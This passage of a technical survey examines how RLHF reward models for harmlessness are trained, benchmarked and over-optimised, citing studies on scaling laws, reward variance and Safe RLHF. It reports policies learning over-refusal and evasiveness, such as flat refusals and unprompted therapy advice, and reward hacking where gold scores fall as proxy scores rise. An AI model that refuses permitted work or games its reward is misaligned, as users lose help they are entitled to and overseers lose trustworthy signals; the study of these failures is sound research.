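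The labels probably don't fully explain this behavior. The policy could learn to recommend therapy to someone who is mildly annoyed even if no worker preferred that reply, so it seems more likely that the policy generalized such replies from hostile prompts to ordinary ones. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem. This gives the policy more training on being helpful, but it doesn't change how the reward model scores a flat refusal of a hostile request.

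In *Constitutional AI*, a later Anthropic project, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) attribute the earlier assistant's evasiveness to crowdworkers, who had rewarded it in their labels. They add that after one objectionable question, the assistant could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. For their evaluation, they told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive reply when two were equally harmless. They say this instruction is why the assistant trained on human data for both helpfulness and harmlessness scored only modestly higher on harmlessness than one trained on helpfulness alone.

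They also replaced the human harmlessness labels with a language model's comparisons of pairs of replies, based on a short list of written principles. They trained the reward model on these comparisons and the human helpfulness data. The resulting policies were less harmful at a given level of helpfulness, and they explained their objections. This fits the diagnosis, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because the team had first fine-tuned the policy on replies that the policy itself had criticised and rewritten.

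### Measuring the rise and fall

Finding the point at which training starts to hurt requires many measurements of the target, and human ratings are expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* avoids the cost by letting a reward model stand in for people:

1. A reward model with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had trained for its instruction-following models, serves as the "gold" model. Its score is the target by definition.
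2. The gold model labels 100,000 pairs of replies, always preferring the one it scores higher.
3. Proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters learn from 90,000 of those labels.
4. A policy with 1.2 billion parameters optimises a proxy's score by best-of-N or by PPO, usually with no KL penalty, and the gold model scores the output.

In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and the starting policy's gold score set to zero, the curves that fitted best were

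$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ determines the early gain, $\beta$ determines how quickly errors erode it, and both have separate values for each method. The researchers fitted the best-of-N formula on data up to N = 1,000, then tested it up to N = 60,000, where its predictions held.

The reinforcement learning curve peaks where its slope is zero, at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. The gain falls back to zero when $d$ is $e$ times as large, at a KL divergence about 7.4 times that at the peak. For best-of-N, the gain reaches zero at four times the peak's KL divergence. The peak is very sensitive to $\beta$, as these invented coefficients show, with $\alpha$ set to 1 in both columns.

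| KL divergence | Gold score, β = 0.40 | Gold score, β = 0.36 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.52 | 1.59 |
| 20 | 1.79 | 2.06 |
| 60 | 1.40 | 2.04 |
| 148 | 0.00 | 1.22 |

In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was nearly the same for every size of proxy reward model, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the models grew. Lowering $\beta$ by 10% moves the peak from a KL divergence of 20 to 35. Larger reward models therefore allowed more training before the decline, but the early gains were about the same.

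More data also helped, though the coefficients followed no clear trend. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Four times as much new data helped substantially, but repeating the same data four times made no difference. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than the smaller one because it started from a higher level, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

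The researchers attribute most of the fall to replies outside the range of the training data. A reward model may learn that longer answers are better because that was true of the answers it saw, and the policy then writes answers that are far too long. The researchers had seen this happen in other experiments. Independent, normally distributed errors in the proxy would not by themselves explain the fall, since a high score would still favour better replies. If the gold score is also normally distributed and varies as much as the errors, half of any increase in the proxy score reflects a real improvement.

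KL divergence is a poor way to compare reinforcement learning with best-of-N. Reinforcement learning needed a much higher KL divergence to reach the same gold score, presumably because many of its changes to the policy are unrelated to the reward. At equal proxy scores, the two methods' gold scores were much more similar, and reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher peak gold score. A best-of-N test at a KL divergence of 5 therefore can't show whether a policy trained to the same KL divergence with reinforcement learning is safe.

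Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO-style methods when GPT-4's judgements of the replies replace the gold score. Correcting for length during training didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

The gold model is itself a reward model with the same architecture as the proxies, so they may make some of the same mistakes, and its labels are perfectly consistent, unlike people's. More importantly, the experiment measures only the gap between the proxy and the source of its labels, not the gap between those labels and what people actually want. The researchers name this omission as the main limitation of their work. If a gold model valued flat refusals as highly as Anthropic's crowdworkers did, a policy that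 learned to refuse everything hostile would count as a success.

### How much a set of comparisons can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, take up the part that lacked a clean trend: how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons. In their simplified model, the true quality of each reply is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. They prove that a policy with a KL divergence of at most $K$, using $M$ comparisons, can improve on the starting policy by at most

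$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance that a given reply is a possible answer to the current prompt. The second term in the minimum comes from counting replies. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different replies and carry no information about any others, so a policy can do no better than pick the best of those that are possible answers to the current prompt. The expected best of $m$ draws from a normal distribution is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean, a bound that grows extremely slowly with $m$.

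If every reply is relevant to every prompt ($p=1$) and $K$ is large, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit only from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations. The formula also indicates how far a policy can usefully move. For 42,000 comparisons, the size of Anthropic's core harmlessness set, the limit stops rising at a KL divergence of about 11 if $p=1$, and at about 4 if $p$ is one in a thousand. Bai and colleagues report that their KL divergence was typically below 100. That doesn't prove they trained too far, because much of the KL divergence in reinforcement learning comes from changes that don't affect the reward.

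Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted trend with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each number of comparisons $M$, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N reached at any N up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, against 99.0% for $\log M$, 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$ itself. The $\log M$ curve fitted slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ when the labels were noisy, but $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted significantly better for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels. Under either curve, each additional comparison adds less than the last.

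The experiment used best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled replies that approximates the ideal result of KL-penalised training, without training a policy. All labels came from the gold model. Comparisons were added by adding prompts, so the experiment can't separate the value of more comparisons from the value of more varied prompts. The theory treats the qualities of replies as independent, so knowing that one polite refusal is good gives no information about a similar one. This is an important omission because real reward models do generalise between similar replies, which could make each comparison more useful than the formula allows, or spread an error further.

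### Toxicity measured outside the loop

A developer can also track toxicity directly during training with a measure that is not part of the reward. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *HRLAIF*, did this at Tencent while training a 13-billion-parameter model. They had GPT-3.5 compare replies in place of human raters, trained a reward model on its choices, and used PPO to train the policy against that reward model. At intervals, they gave the policy 6,500 toxic prompts about minority groups and used a separate toxicity classifier to judge the replies.

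The classifier marked 1.84% of replies as toxic before training and 0.76% after 360 steps. The reward rose over the same period, so the proxy improved along with this independent measure of toxicity. But the average score on four tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding fell from 47.3 to 39.4, a decline that neither the reward nor the toxicity rate reflected.

Human evaluators found a similar split when they judged replies to 240 prompts. They judged whether each reply was satisfactory, meaning honest, harmless and helpful, and separately whether they preferred it to the starting model's reply.

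| Stage of training | Satisfactory | Preferred to starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 62.9% | 50.0% |
| Early | 62.5% | 51.5% |
| Middle | 58.3% | 58.1% |
| Late | 54.6% | 54.4% |

By the middle of training, people preferred the new replies more often even though fewer of them were satisfactory. The team found that the policy had learned to write more detailed replies in a more appealing style, and that the extra detail introduced more errors. The number of satisfactory replies fell by only 11 out of 240 between the start and middle of training, but it kept falling afterward, and the decline matches the test scores. Researchers normally check a reward model against human preference, but here human preference was also a misleading proxy.

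The labels were an obvious cause. GPT-3.5's preferences agreed with human checkers 48% of the time on multiple-choice questions, no better than chance, and 56% of the time on mathematics. The improved method, HRLAIF, checks final answers against known solutions before comparing replies, which raised these figures to 82% and 80%. It also adds about 1,000 pairs in which a harmless rewrite is preferred to the policy's own harmful reply. At step 360, the average test score was 47.3, the same as before training, and toxicity was 0.61%. Human evaluators rated 65% of replies satisfactory.

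At that step, the two methods' toxicity rates, 0.76% and 0.61%, differ by about ten replies out of 6,500, and each method was trained only once, so the difference could easily be chance. The fall from 1.84% is much clearer, but as with Reinforce-Detoxify, some of it could come from the policy avoiding the subject.

### What each remedy repairs

Researchers have several ways to limit over-optimisation, but they don't work in cases like this one. A user wants help writing a false police report about a neighbour. One reply says only "I can't help with that." The other also declines, but explains that a false report could get an innocent man arrested, and suggests complaining to the council about the noise. The developer wants the second reply, but suppose 60% of red-teaming workers pick it as the more harmful one because it engages with the request. The fitted reward is then 0.41 higher for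 the flat refusal.

A KL penalty can prevent the crudest failures, such as the gibberish that Faal and colleagues got without it. In the police-report example, the exact solution multiplies the odds of the flat refusal over the explanation by $e^{0.41/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is now the penalty coefficient. This factor is 1.5 at $\beta=1$ and 7.6 at $\beta=0.2$. A stronger penalty makes the shift towards the flat refusal smaller, but no value of $\beta$ reverses it.

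Even for errors outside the training data, the KL penalty may help less than people expect. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, with or without the penalty. Adding the penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance but did not measurably raise the gold score, so it acted like early stopping. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. Li and colleagues used a KL penalty and also capped the reward, but their policy's test scores still fell.

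**Early stopping** keeps a version of the policy saved before the decline, but the developer needs a measure other than the training reward model's score to tell when the decline begins. The held-out reward model of Bai and colleagues could serve, though it would also have scored the flat refusal highly. A toxicity classifier would classify both replies about the police report as non-toxic, so it would give no reason to stop. Stopping earlier also leaves more of the starting policy's behaviour in place, including its harmful replies.

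**An ensemble** combines several reward models, for instance by taking their average or lowest score. If each of five models has an independent 10% chance of overrating a strange reply, all five overrate it only once in 100,000 cases, so the lowest score is a good safeguard. The benefit depends on the errors being independent. Write each model's error as $b+\varepsilon_i$, where $b$ is common to all of them and the $\varepsilon_i$ are independent with variance $s^2$. The average of $k$ models has an error of

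$$b+\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\varepsilon_i$$

whose random part has variance $s^2/k$. More models shrink the random part and leave $b$ as it was. Five models trained on the same crowdworkers' choices would all learn to put the flat refusal first, and taking the lowest score wouldn't help. Models built on the same base may also share the biases that Christian and colleagues traced to the base model. *Helping or Herding?* reaches a similar verdict in its subtitle, which says that ensembles mitigate reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

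**Fresh preference data** is the most thorough of these remedies, because people judge the replies that the policy has learned to write. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare replies from their latest policies, retrained the reward model and trained new policies, roughly weekly for about five weeks. To rule out the effect of more data, they compared two training runs with equal numbers of comparisons. One used only the original data, and the other used an even mixture of comparisons from the original data, best-of-N replies and the updated policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

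Choices between replies also get harder to predict as the policy improves. The reward model trained on all the data predicted 74% of held-out choices between the original replies, but only 67% of those between replies from the updated policies. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* estimates the benefit of splitting training into $k$ rounds as $\beta d\log k$, assuming that the coefficients stay the same in every round and the rounds' distances sum to $d$. With the invented coefficients above ($\beta=0.40$ and a KL divergence of 20), two rounds would raise the gold score from 1.79 to 3.03. The formula cannot hold for many short rounds, since it implies that the benefit grows without limit.

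New comparisons correct the reward model where it mispredicts what people would choose. In the police-report example it predicts their choices correctly, so another thousand workers with the same instruction would produce the same 60/40 split and only make the estimate of 0.41 more precise. An instruction to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies could change the split, because workers would be judging something different. The weekly updates didn't test whether new comparisons improve the scoring of harmlessness, since all 22,000 were about helpfulness.

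## Whether a more accurate reward model gives a safer model

Training a policy with every available reward model would be expensive, so developers usually compare reward models by accuracy. They hold back some comparisons from training and count how often the reward model scores the preferred reply higher. For $n$ held-out pairs,

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[r(x_i,y_{c,i})>r(x_i,y_{r,i})\big]$$

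The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and random guessing gets 50%. Measuring accuracy doesn't require a policy, and a reward model's arbitrary zero point doesn't affect it because both replies answer the same prompt. But accuracy ignores how far apart the two scores are, and it is only as informative as the pairs and labels in the test.

### Two benchmarks that treat refusals differently

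*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts in six areas, including safety. The 450 safety prompts follow CoCoNot, an existing collection of requests that a model should decline fully or partly. Each prompt has four replies, one that declines and three that comply, and a reward model passes only if it scores the refusal highest. Random guessing would pass 25% of the time. In one example, a user wants to build a homemade tattoo gun. The correct reply declines and mentions infections and scarring, while the other three give instructions.

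The 21 leading models in the paper scored between 88% and 97% on safety, compared with 35% to 66% on following precise instructions. The safety scores are less impressive than they look because the correct reply is always the refusal, so a scorer that only detected refusals would get 100%. The harmless-only reward models of Tanwar and Atanasova, which almost never preferred an answer to a prompt that merely sounded dangerous, would probably do very well. The wrong replies may also be easy to spot for other reasons. Recent language models refused so reliably that Malik and colleagues had to get some of the compliant replies from deliberately unsafe models, or from ordinary models instructed by system prompt to comply.

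A good overall score doesn't guarantee a good safety score. Of the seven small reward models the team trained on the same combined preference data, the one built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct had the highest average over the six areas (73.3%) but the lowest safety score (79.8%).

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses a less binary notion of harmlessness. Its 1,021 harmful prompts come mostly from real conversations with chatbots and cover 12 categories, such as violent crime, privacy and self-harm. For each prompt, GPT-4 listed up to five features that a harmless reply should have, then scored replies from several language models on a scale of 1 to 5. The team turned these scores into 7,064 pairs of replies and 1,677 best-of-N lists. A reward model passes a list only if it scores the winner above every other reply.

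If two replies are equally harmless, the one that offers more guidance gets the higher score. In the police-report example, the reply that explains the danger and suggests complaining to the council should therefore beat "I can't help with that." A reward model that had learned to favour flat refusals would lose points here but not on the safety part of RewardBench 2. Two reward models appear in both papers:

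| Reward model | RewardBench 2, safety | RMB, harmless pairs | RMB, harmless lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 93.3% | 75.9% | 60.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 94.2% | 72.1% | 56.1% |

The treatment of refusals can't explain the whole gap, because RMB also has different prompts and noisier labels. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4's choice on 78% of a sample of harmlessness pairs, so a reward model that predicted human choices perfectly would score only about 78%. GPT-4o did best overall on harmlessness, with 81.4% on pairs and 68.2% on lists, perhaps partly because the labels came from an earlier model by the same developer. Reward models tended to do well on non-violent crime and poorly on privacy, and some scored below chance on sex-related prompts.

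Among the ten leading reward models, Zhou and colleagues found that those ranking higher on helpfulness tended to rank lower on harmlessness, with a rank correlation of −0.57. They point to a real conflict between the two, since refusing to explain how to build a bomb is harmless but unhelpful. However, some of the negative correlation probably comes from looking only at the top ten, because a model with a poor harmlessness score can get in only if its helpfulness score is high, and vice versa. Across all 19 models in the paper's ranking, the correlation is about +0.67 when each model's pair and list scores are averaged. Better reward models are generally better at both, and the trade-off appears only among the strongest.

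### From benchmark score to trained policy

Malik and colleagues checked whether their benchmark predicts results in practice. For best-of-N, an 8-billion-parameter policy called Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 replies to each prompt from seven tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding and instruction-following. The team then calculated how well the policy would have scored with each of 113 reward models choosing among its replies. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated strongly (0.87) with the policy's average results, but none of the seven tests measures safety. The team also chose a fairly weak policy because stronger ones got so many answers right that the choice between samples mattered less.

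Zhou and colleagues used reward models to choose the best of five replies on external tests, including AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. They then compared the results with the models' RMB scores. The correlations were positive across the tests, while scores on the original RewardBench correlated poorly with the same results. This is some evidence that a more accurate reward model selects safer replies, but they didn't train a policy because reinforcement learning was too slow and unstable.

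Reinforcement learning gave Malik and colleagues a different picture. They used PPO to train the same Tulu policy with 17 reward models and averaged the results over nine tests, on which the untrained policy scored 54.1. These four runs show the pattern:

| Reward model | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same base as the policy, two preference datasets | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
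| Same base, one dataset, high learning rate | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Same base, trained on reversed labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Different base (Llama 3.1 8B Instruct), two datasets | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

A very bad reward model ruined the policy. But nine reward models from the policy's lineage, with benchmark scores from 50 to 69, produced policies scoring between 59.5 and 60.7. Of the 17 reward models, the one with the highest benchmark score worked best for best-of-16 sampling, but PPO with it barely improved the policy.

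Malik and colleagues think this gap arises mainly because the reward model and the policy came from different post-trained models. Changing the KL coefficient didn't remove it. PPO also worked less well when the reward model was trained on prompts unlike those used for PPO. The team advises developers to use a high-scoring reward model's training recipe on their own base model instead of downloading the reward model. The paper reports only an average over the nine tests, so it doesn't show whether any of these policies became safer.

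### Why a perfectly accurate reward model can teach slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give a mathematical reason why accuracy isn't enough for reinforcement learning. A policy learns from the differences between the scores of replies it actually writes. They measure these differences by the reward variance,

$$V(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[(r(x,y)-\bar r(x))^2\big]$$

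where $\bar r(x)$ is the average score of the policy's replies to prompt $x$. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so a reward model can rank every reply correctly and still have a variance close to zero.

Suppose a policy gives harmless advice in half its replies, harmful advice in almost all the others, and a death threat in one of every 100,000. The true order, from best to worst, is harmless advice, harmful advice, death threat.

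| | Harmless advice | Harmful advice | Threat | Pairs ranked correctly | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward model | 1.00 | 0.98 | −1.00 | 3 of 3 | 0.00014 |
| Second reward model | 1.00 | −0.90 | −0.80 | 2 of 3 | 0.90 |

The first reward model is perfectly accurate, but almost all the spread in its scores comes from a reply the policy hardly ever writes. The second wrongly ranks the threat above the harmful advice, but it clearly separates the two common replies.

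The effect on training is easiest to see in a simplified policy with one adjustable number for each reply, where raising the number makes that reply more likely. The slope of the average reward with respect to reply $y$'s number is $\pi(y)(r(y)-\bar r)$. For the harmless advice, this is about 0.005 with the first reward model and 0.475 with the second, so the second pushes the policy towards harmless advice about 95 times as hard. Squaring the slopes and adding them up gives

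$$\sum_y \pi(y)^2(r(y)-\bar r)^2\ \le\ \sum_y \pi(y)(r(y)-\bar r)^2 = V$$

because no probability is greater than 1. The overall slope is therefore at most $\sqrt V$. The KL penalty doesn't help at the start, since its slope is zero when the policy equals the reference.

A small slope at the start wouldn't matter much if it grew quickly. Razin and colleagues prove that it can't, even for ordinary language models that generate one token at a time. If $\bar V$ is the average initial variance over the training prompts, the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount $\gamma$ is at least

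$$t_\gamma \ \ge\ c\,\bar V^{-1/3}$$

The constant $c$ depends on $\gamma$, the KL coefficient, the maximum reply length and the network. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is 10 times longer. The minimum applies to the true reward as well as the proxy.

Two more theorems apply to the simplified policy when it is trained with exact gradients. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that improves the true reward arbitrarily slowly. There is also an almost completely inaccurate one that improves it fast, because it gives a very high score to a single excellent reply. In the second theorem, one reward model can improve the true reward faster than another for some starting policies and more slowly for others, even if all the policies start with the same average true reward. This might explain some of the lineage effect in the PPO results, but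 Malik and colleagues didn't measure reward variance.

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, using ArmoRM's scores instead of human judgments as the true reward. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, varying how many of the training pairs came from the policy and how many from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of replies by other models. They made a sixth by moving ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order. After putting all the rewards on a common scale, they trained a policy with each of these six models and another directly on ArmoRM. The table leaves out two of the five trained reward models.

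| Reward | Variance | Accuracy, policy's replies | Accuracy, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed version raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. Even training directly on ArmoRM was less effective for the first couple of epochs (passes over the training prompts) than training on one of its imperfect imitations. Across the six reward models, excluding ArmoRM, the correlation between variance and the gain in true reward after one epoch was 0.83. The correlation with that gain was −0.40 for accuracy averaged over both kinds of pairs, and 0.94 for the average of variance and accuracy.

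The negative correlation shouldn't be taken as a general rule, because it comes from only six reward models, one of which is perfectly accurate by construction. High variance also doesn't guarantee that the true reward will rise with the reward model's score. In a second experiment with public reward models, training with the highest-variance model increased its score the most, but the true reward didn't rise to match because the model was inaccurate. Accuracy also matters more in longer runs. Razin and colleagues found that the true reward levelled off sooner with imperfect reward models and could then fall, as in the scaling-law experiments. For best-of-N, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal because only the ranking of outputs matters.

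These experiments used a general-purpose reward, but low variance is plausibly a problem for harmlessness too. A policy that already refuses most harmful requests may write several slightly different refusals to each one. If the reward model gives them all nearly the same score, the policy will be slow to learn which refusals are more useful.

### A cleaned dataset and four trained policies

Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. They first cleaned the HH dataset by asking GPT-4 four times which reply in each pair was better, without regard to the recorded label. These are the results for their training set and for the test set of harmlessness comparisons:

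| GPT-4's verdict | Training set | Harmless test set |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the recorded choice | 51,714 | 799 |
| Prefers the other reply | 20,938 | 485 |
| Toxic even in the chosen reply | 634 | 903 |
| Vague (two votes each way) | 2,368 | 116 |
| Identical or empty replies | 602 | 4 |

The cleaned version, CHH-RLHF, keeps only the pairs in the first two rows. In the harmless test set, 39% of the pairs were toxic, close to the 43.7% of chosen replies that Chehbouni and colleagues judged harmful by hand. In the training set, under 1% were toxic. If the harmlessness pairs in the training set were also toxic at the 39% rate, there could be only about 1,600 of them among its 76,256 pairs. The training set therefore seems to consist almost entirely of helpfulness data.

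As with Gemini's verdicts on HH, some of the 485 reversed labels may not be workers' mistakes, because GPT-4 was told to value helpfulness and harmlessness equally. Accuracy on CHH-RLHF is therefore best read as agreement with GPT-4.

Liu and colleagues then used PPO to train Alpaca-7B with each of four reward models of about the same size. They scored the policies with Starling-34B, a larger reward model whose scores were reasonably consistent with human ratings. Three postgraduates compared each policy's replies with the chosen replies in the dataset.

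| Reward model | Accuracy, harmless pairs | Starling-34B score, harmless prompts | Human verdict, mixed prompts (win / tie / lose) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver-7B | 61.8% | −8.9 | 51 / 24 / 25 |
| Ziya-7B | 70.5% | −8.3 | 58 / 20 / 22 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 73.6% | −7.9 | 80 / 12 / 8 |
| Starling-7B | 75.8% | −7.1 | 80 / 18 / 2 |

In the harmlessness column, each increase in reward model accuracy produced a better policy. The reward models' average scores during training would have been a misleading guide to policy quality, because Beaver gave the highest average score and produced the worst policy, while Starling-7B gave the lowest and produced the best.

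The results on harmless prompts come from Starling-34B, which belongs to the same family as the winning reward model and may share its errors. The human comparison avoids that problem, but it mostly measures helpfulness, because the mixed test set has the same low share of toxic pairs as the training set (39 of 5,103). On helpfulness prompts alone, the policy trained with Pythia scored higher than the one trained with Starling-7B, even though Pythia's accuracy on helpful pairs was 8 points lower. Beaver's accuracy on helpful pairs was only 25%. Bai and colleagues' reward models also did worse than chance on one kind of data when trained on the other. Beaver may therefore measure something different from the other reward models, rather than the same thing less accurately.

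The studies conflict less than their titles suggest. On the mixed test set, the four reward models ranged from 46% accuracy, worse than guessing, to 78%. Malik and colleagues also found that bad reward models give bad policies, and that the benefit of higher scores levels off once a reward model is decent. Razin and colleagues deliberately varied reward variance, while Liu and colleagues compared existing models that differed in many ways and didn't report their variance. Accuracy seems useful for ruling out a poor reward model, but it isn't a reliable way to choose between two good ones for reinforcement learning.

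### Accuracy on other wording and other replies

Relying on a single accuracy figure also means assuming that the reward model will score text like the test pairs. In the Pythia-2.8B experiment, the reward model trained only on other models' replies was 76.2% accurate on UltraFeedback, the only figure a public benchmark would have shown, but 58.7% accurate on the replies of the policy it was about to train. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this combination trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

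In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models Under Distribution Shift*, LeVine and colleagues (2023) measured reward models' accuracy when either the prompts or the replies differ from the training data. Accuracy fell in both cases, but it was more sensitive to changes in the replies. This is a problem for reinforcement learning because it deliberately changes the replies.

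Small changes of wording matter too, as the dialect experiments showed. *Reward Auditor* (2025) tests for weaknesses of this kind by altering the text in ways that might occur in real use and checking whether the reward model's confidence in the better reply drops by more than chance would explain. It reports the drop's size and statistical significance. Measuring confidence can reveal a problem that accuracy misses. If a typo shrinks the score gap between a safe and an unsafe reply from 2.0 to 0.2, the ranking is still correct, but the predicted probability that a person prefers the safe reply falls from 88% to 55%. A slightly larger change could then reverse the ranking.

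Researchers who evaluate generated text have dealt with similar problems for years. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) argues that reward models and automatic evaluation metrics do the same job of scoring a model's output, yet researchers in the two fields largely ignore each other's work. As a result, reward model researchers repeat known mistakes, such as letting scores depend on spurious features of the text, and reinvent ways of checking scores against human judgments. The paper also finds that existing metrics beat reward models on some tasks.

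### Using the score as its own evidence

Even a well-tested reward model can't provide independent evidence about a policy trained to raise its score. At the best solution of the KL-penalised objective, the value of the objective is at least as high as it was for the reference policy, whose KL divergence from itself is zero. Writing $\pi^*$ for the trained policy, this means

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

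Training is guaranteed to raise the average score if it changes the policy at all. This holds for any score, even a count of the letter "e". A higher score after training shows that the optimisation worked. In the invented example about the noisy neighbour, training with $\beta=0.2$ raised the average harmlessness score from 0.35 to 1.93, mostly by replacing useful advice with flat refusals.

A reward model's score can mislead even when the policy never trains on it. *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* fine-tunes OPT-350M, a small language model from Meta, on the HH dataset and measures its harmlessness with a reward model's scores. This training didn't guarantee that the scores would rise. But if the reward model had also learned from HH or similar data, it would give high scores to habits the policy picked up from that data, such as failing to answer. The higher scores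 would then show that two models trained on similar labels agree, and a reader couldn't tell from them how many harmful replies remained.

Some independent reward models are still inaccurate. Liu and colleagues found that a GPT-J reward model used in earlier alignment research was right on only 45% of the cleaned harmless pairs, and that its scores for a trained policy's replies matched human scores poorly. Their own evaluation is more careful but not fully independent, because GPT-4 both relabelled the dataset and was one of the judges of the trained policies.

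An independent check needs evidence from a source that doesn't share the reward model's likely errors. A second reward model isn't enough if it has the same base model or learned from the same crowdworkers' choices. People should rate the trained policy's replies, including some of the highest-scoring ones, without knowing which policy wrote them or how they scored. They need to judge whether each reply is acceptable, not just which of two is better. The prompts should include harmless requests that sound dangerous, and refusals should be counted separately, so that a policy can't pass by refusing everything.

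The check also has to include enough replies to detect the improvement the developer claims. Suppose training cuts the share of harmful replies from 10% to 5%. People would have to rate about 430 independent replies from each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, according to the standard formula for comparing two proportions.

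## Reward designs that separate safety from other qualities

A single score can't show whether a reply was safe, useful or pleasant, so several developers have scored safety separately. For Llama 2, released in 2023, Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. It used the safety score instead of the helpfulness score for prompts tagged as risky and for any reply whose safety score fell below a threshold.

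### A limit on average harm

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated helpfulness from harmlessness when collecting labels. Crowdworkers labelled each reply safe or unsafe using the same 14-category check as in BeaverTails, then ranked pairs of replies once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings in the usual way, and a second model, called the cost model, on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. The cost model gives higher scores to more harmful replies.

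If $y_w$ is the more harmful reply in a pair and $y_l$ the less harmful one, the cost model's loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_w)-C(y_l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_w\,C(y_w)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_l\,C(y_l)\big)$$

Here $C$ is the cost, and $s$ is +1 for a reply labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term is the ordinary comparison loss. The other two push the costs of unsafe replies above zero and those of safe replies below it, which fixes the offset for each prompt that comparisons leave undetermined. If two safe resignation letters have costs of −1 and −2, the label terms add up to 0.44. Adding 3 to both costs doesn't change the comparison term, but it raises the sum of the label terms to 3.44.

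Ideally, no reply would have a cost above zero. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that this is hard to achieve with a neural network, because the limit applies to every possible reply. Dai and colleagues therefore maximise the average reward while keeping the average cost, plus an adjustable constant, at or below zero.

A Lagrange multiplier, $\lambda\ge0$, enforces the limit by setting how much weight harm gets in training. Training pushes the policy to raise the average of $R-\lambda C$, where $R$ is the helpfulness reward and $C$ is the cost. The algorithm raises $\lambda$ while the average cost is over the limit and lowers it while the average is under. Suppose a harmful reply has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, and a refusal has a reward of 0 and a cost of −2. At $\lambda=0.5$, the harmful reply scores 2 and the refusal scores 1. At $\lambda=1$,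 the harmful reply scores 1 and the refusal scores 2. A fixed $\lambda$ would keep pushing the policy towards refusals even after the average cost had fallen below the limit.

The team trained Alpaca-7B in three rounds and wrote new attack prompts from the second round on, because the policy had learned to handle most of the old ones. They report that human evaluators found the final model more helpful and more harmless, and that an adjustable penalty for harmful output balanced the two goals better than a fixed weighting did.

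The main weakness of Safe RLHF is that it limits only the average cost. Nine replies with a cost of −2 and one harmful reply with a cost of 10 have an average cost of −0.8, which is within a limit of zero. A policy could even offset a harmful reply by lowering the cost of replies that were already safe. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained policy meets the limit, and proposes a version that meets it with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another successor that constrains the whole distribution of costs. These methods control the cost model's scores more tightly without making the model better at recognising harm.

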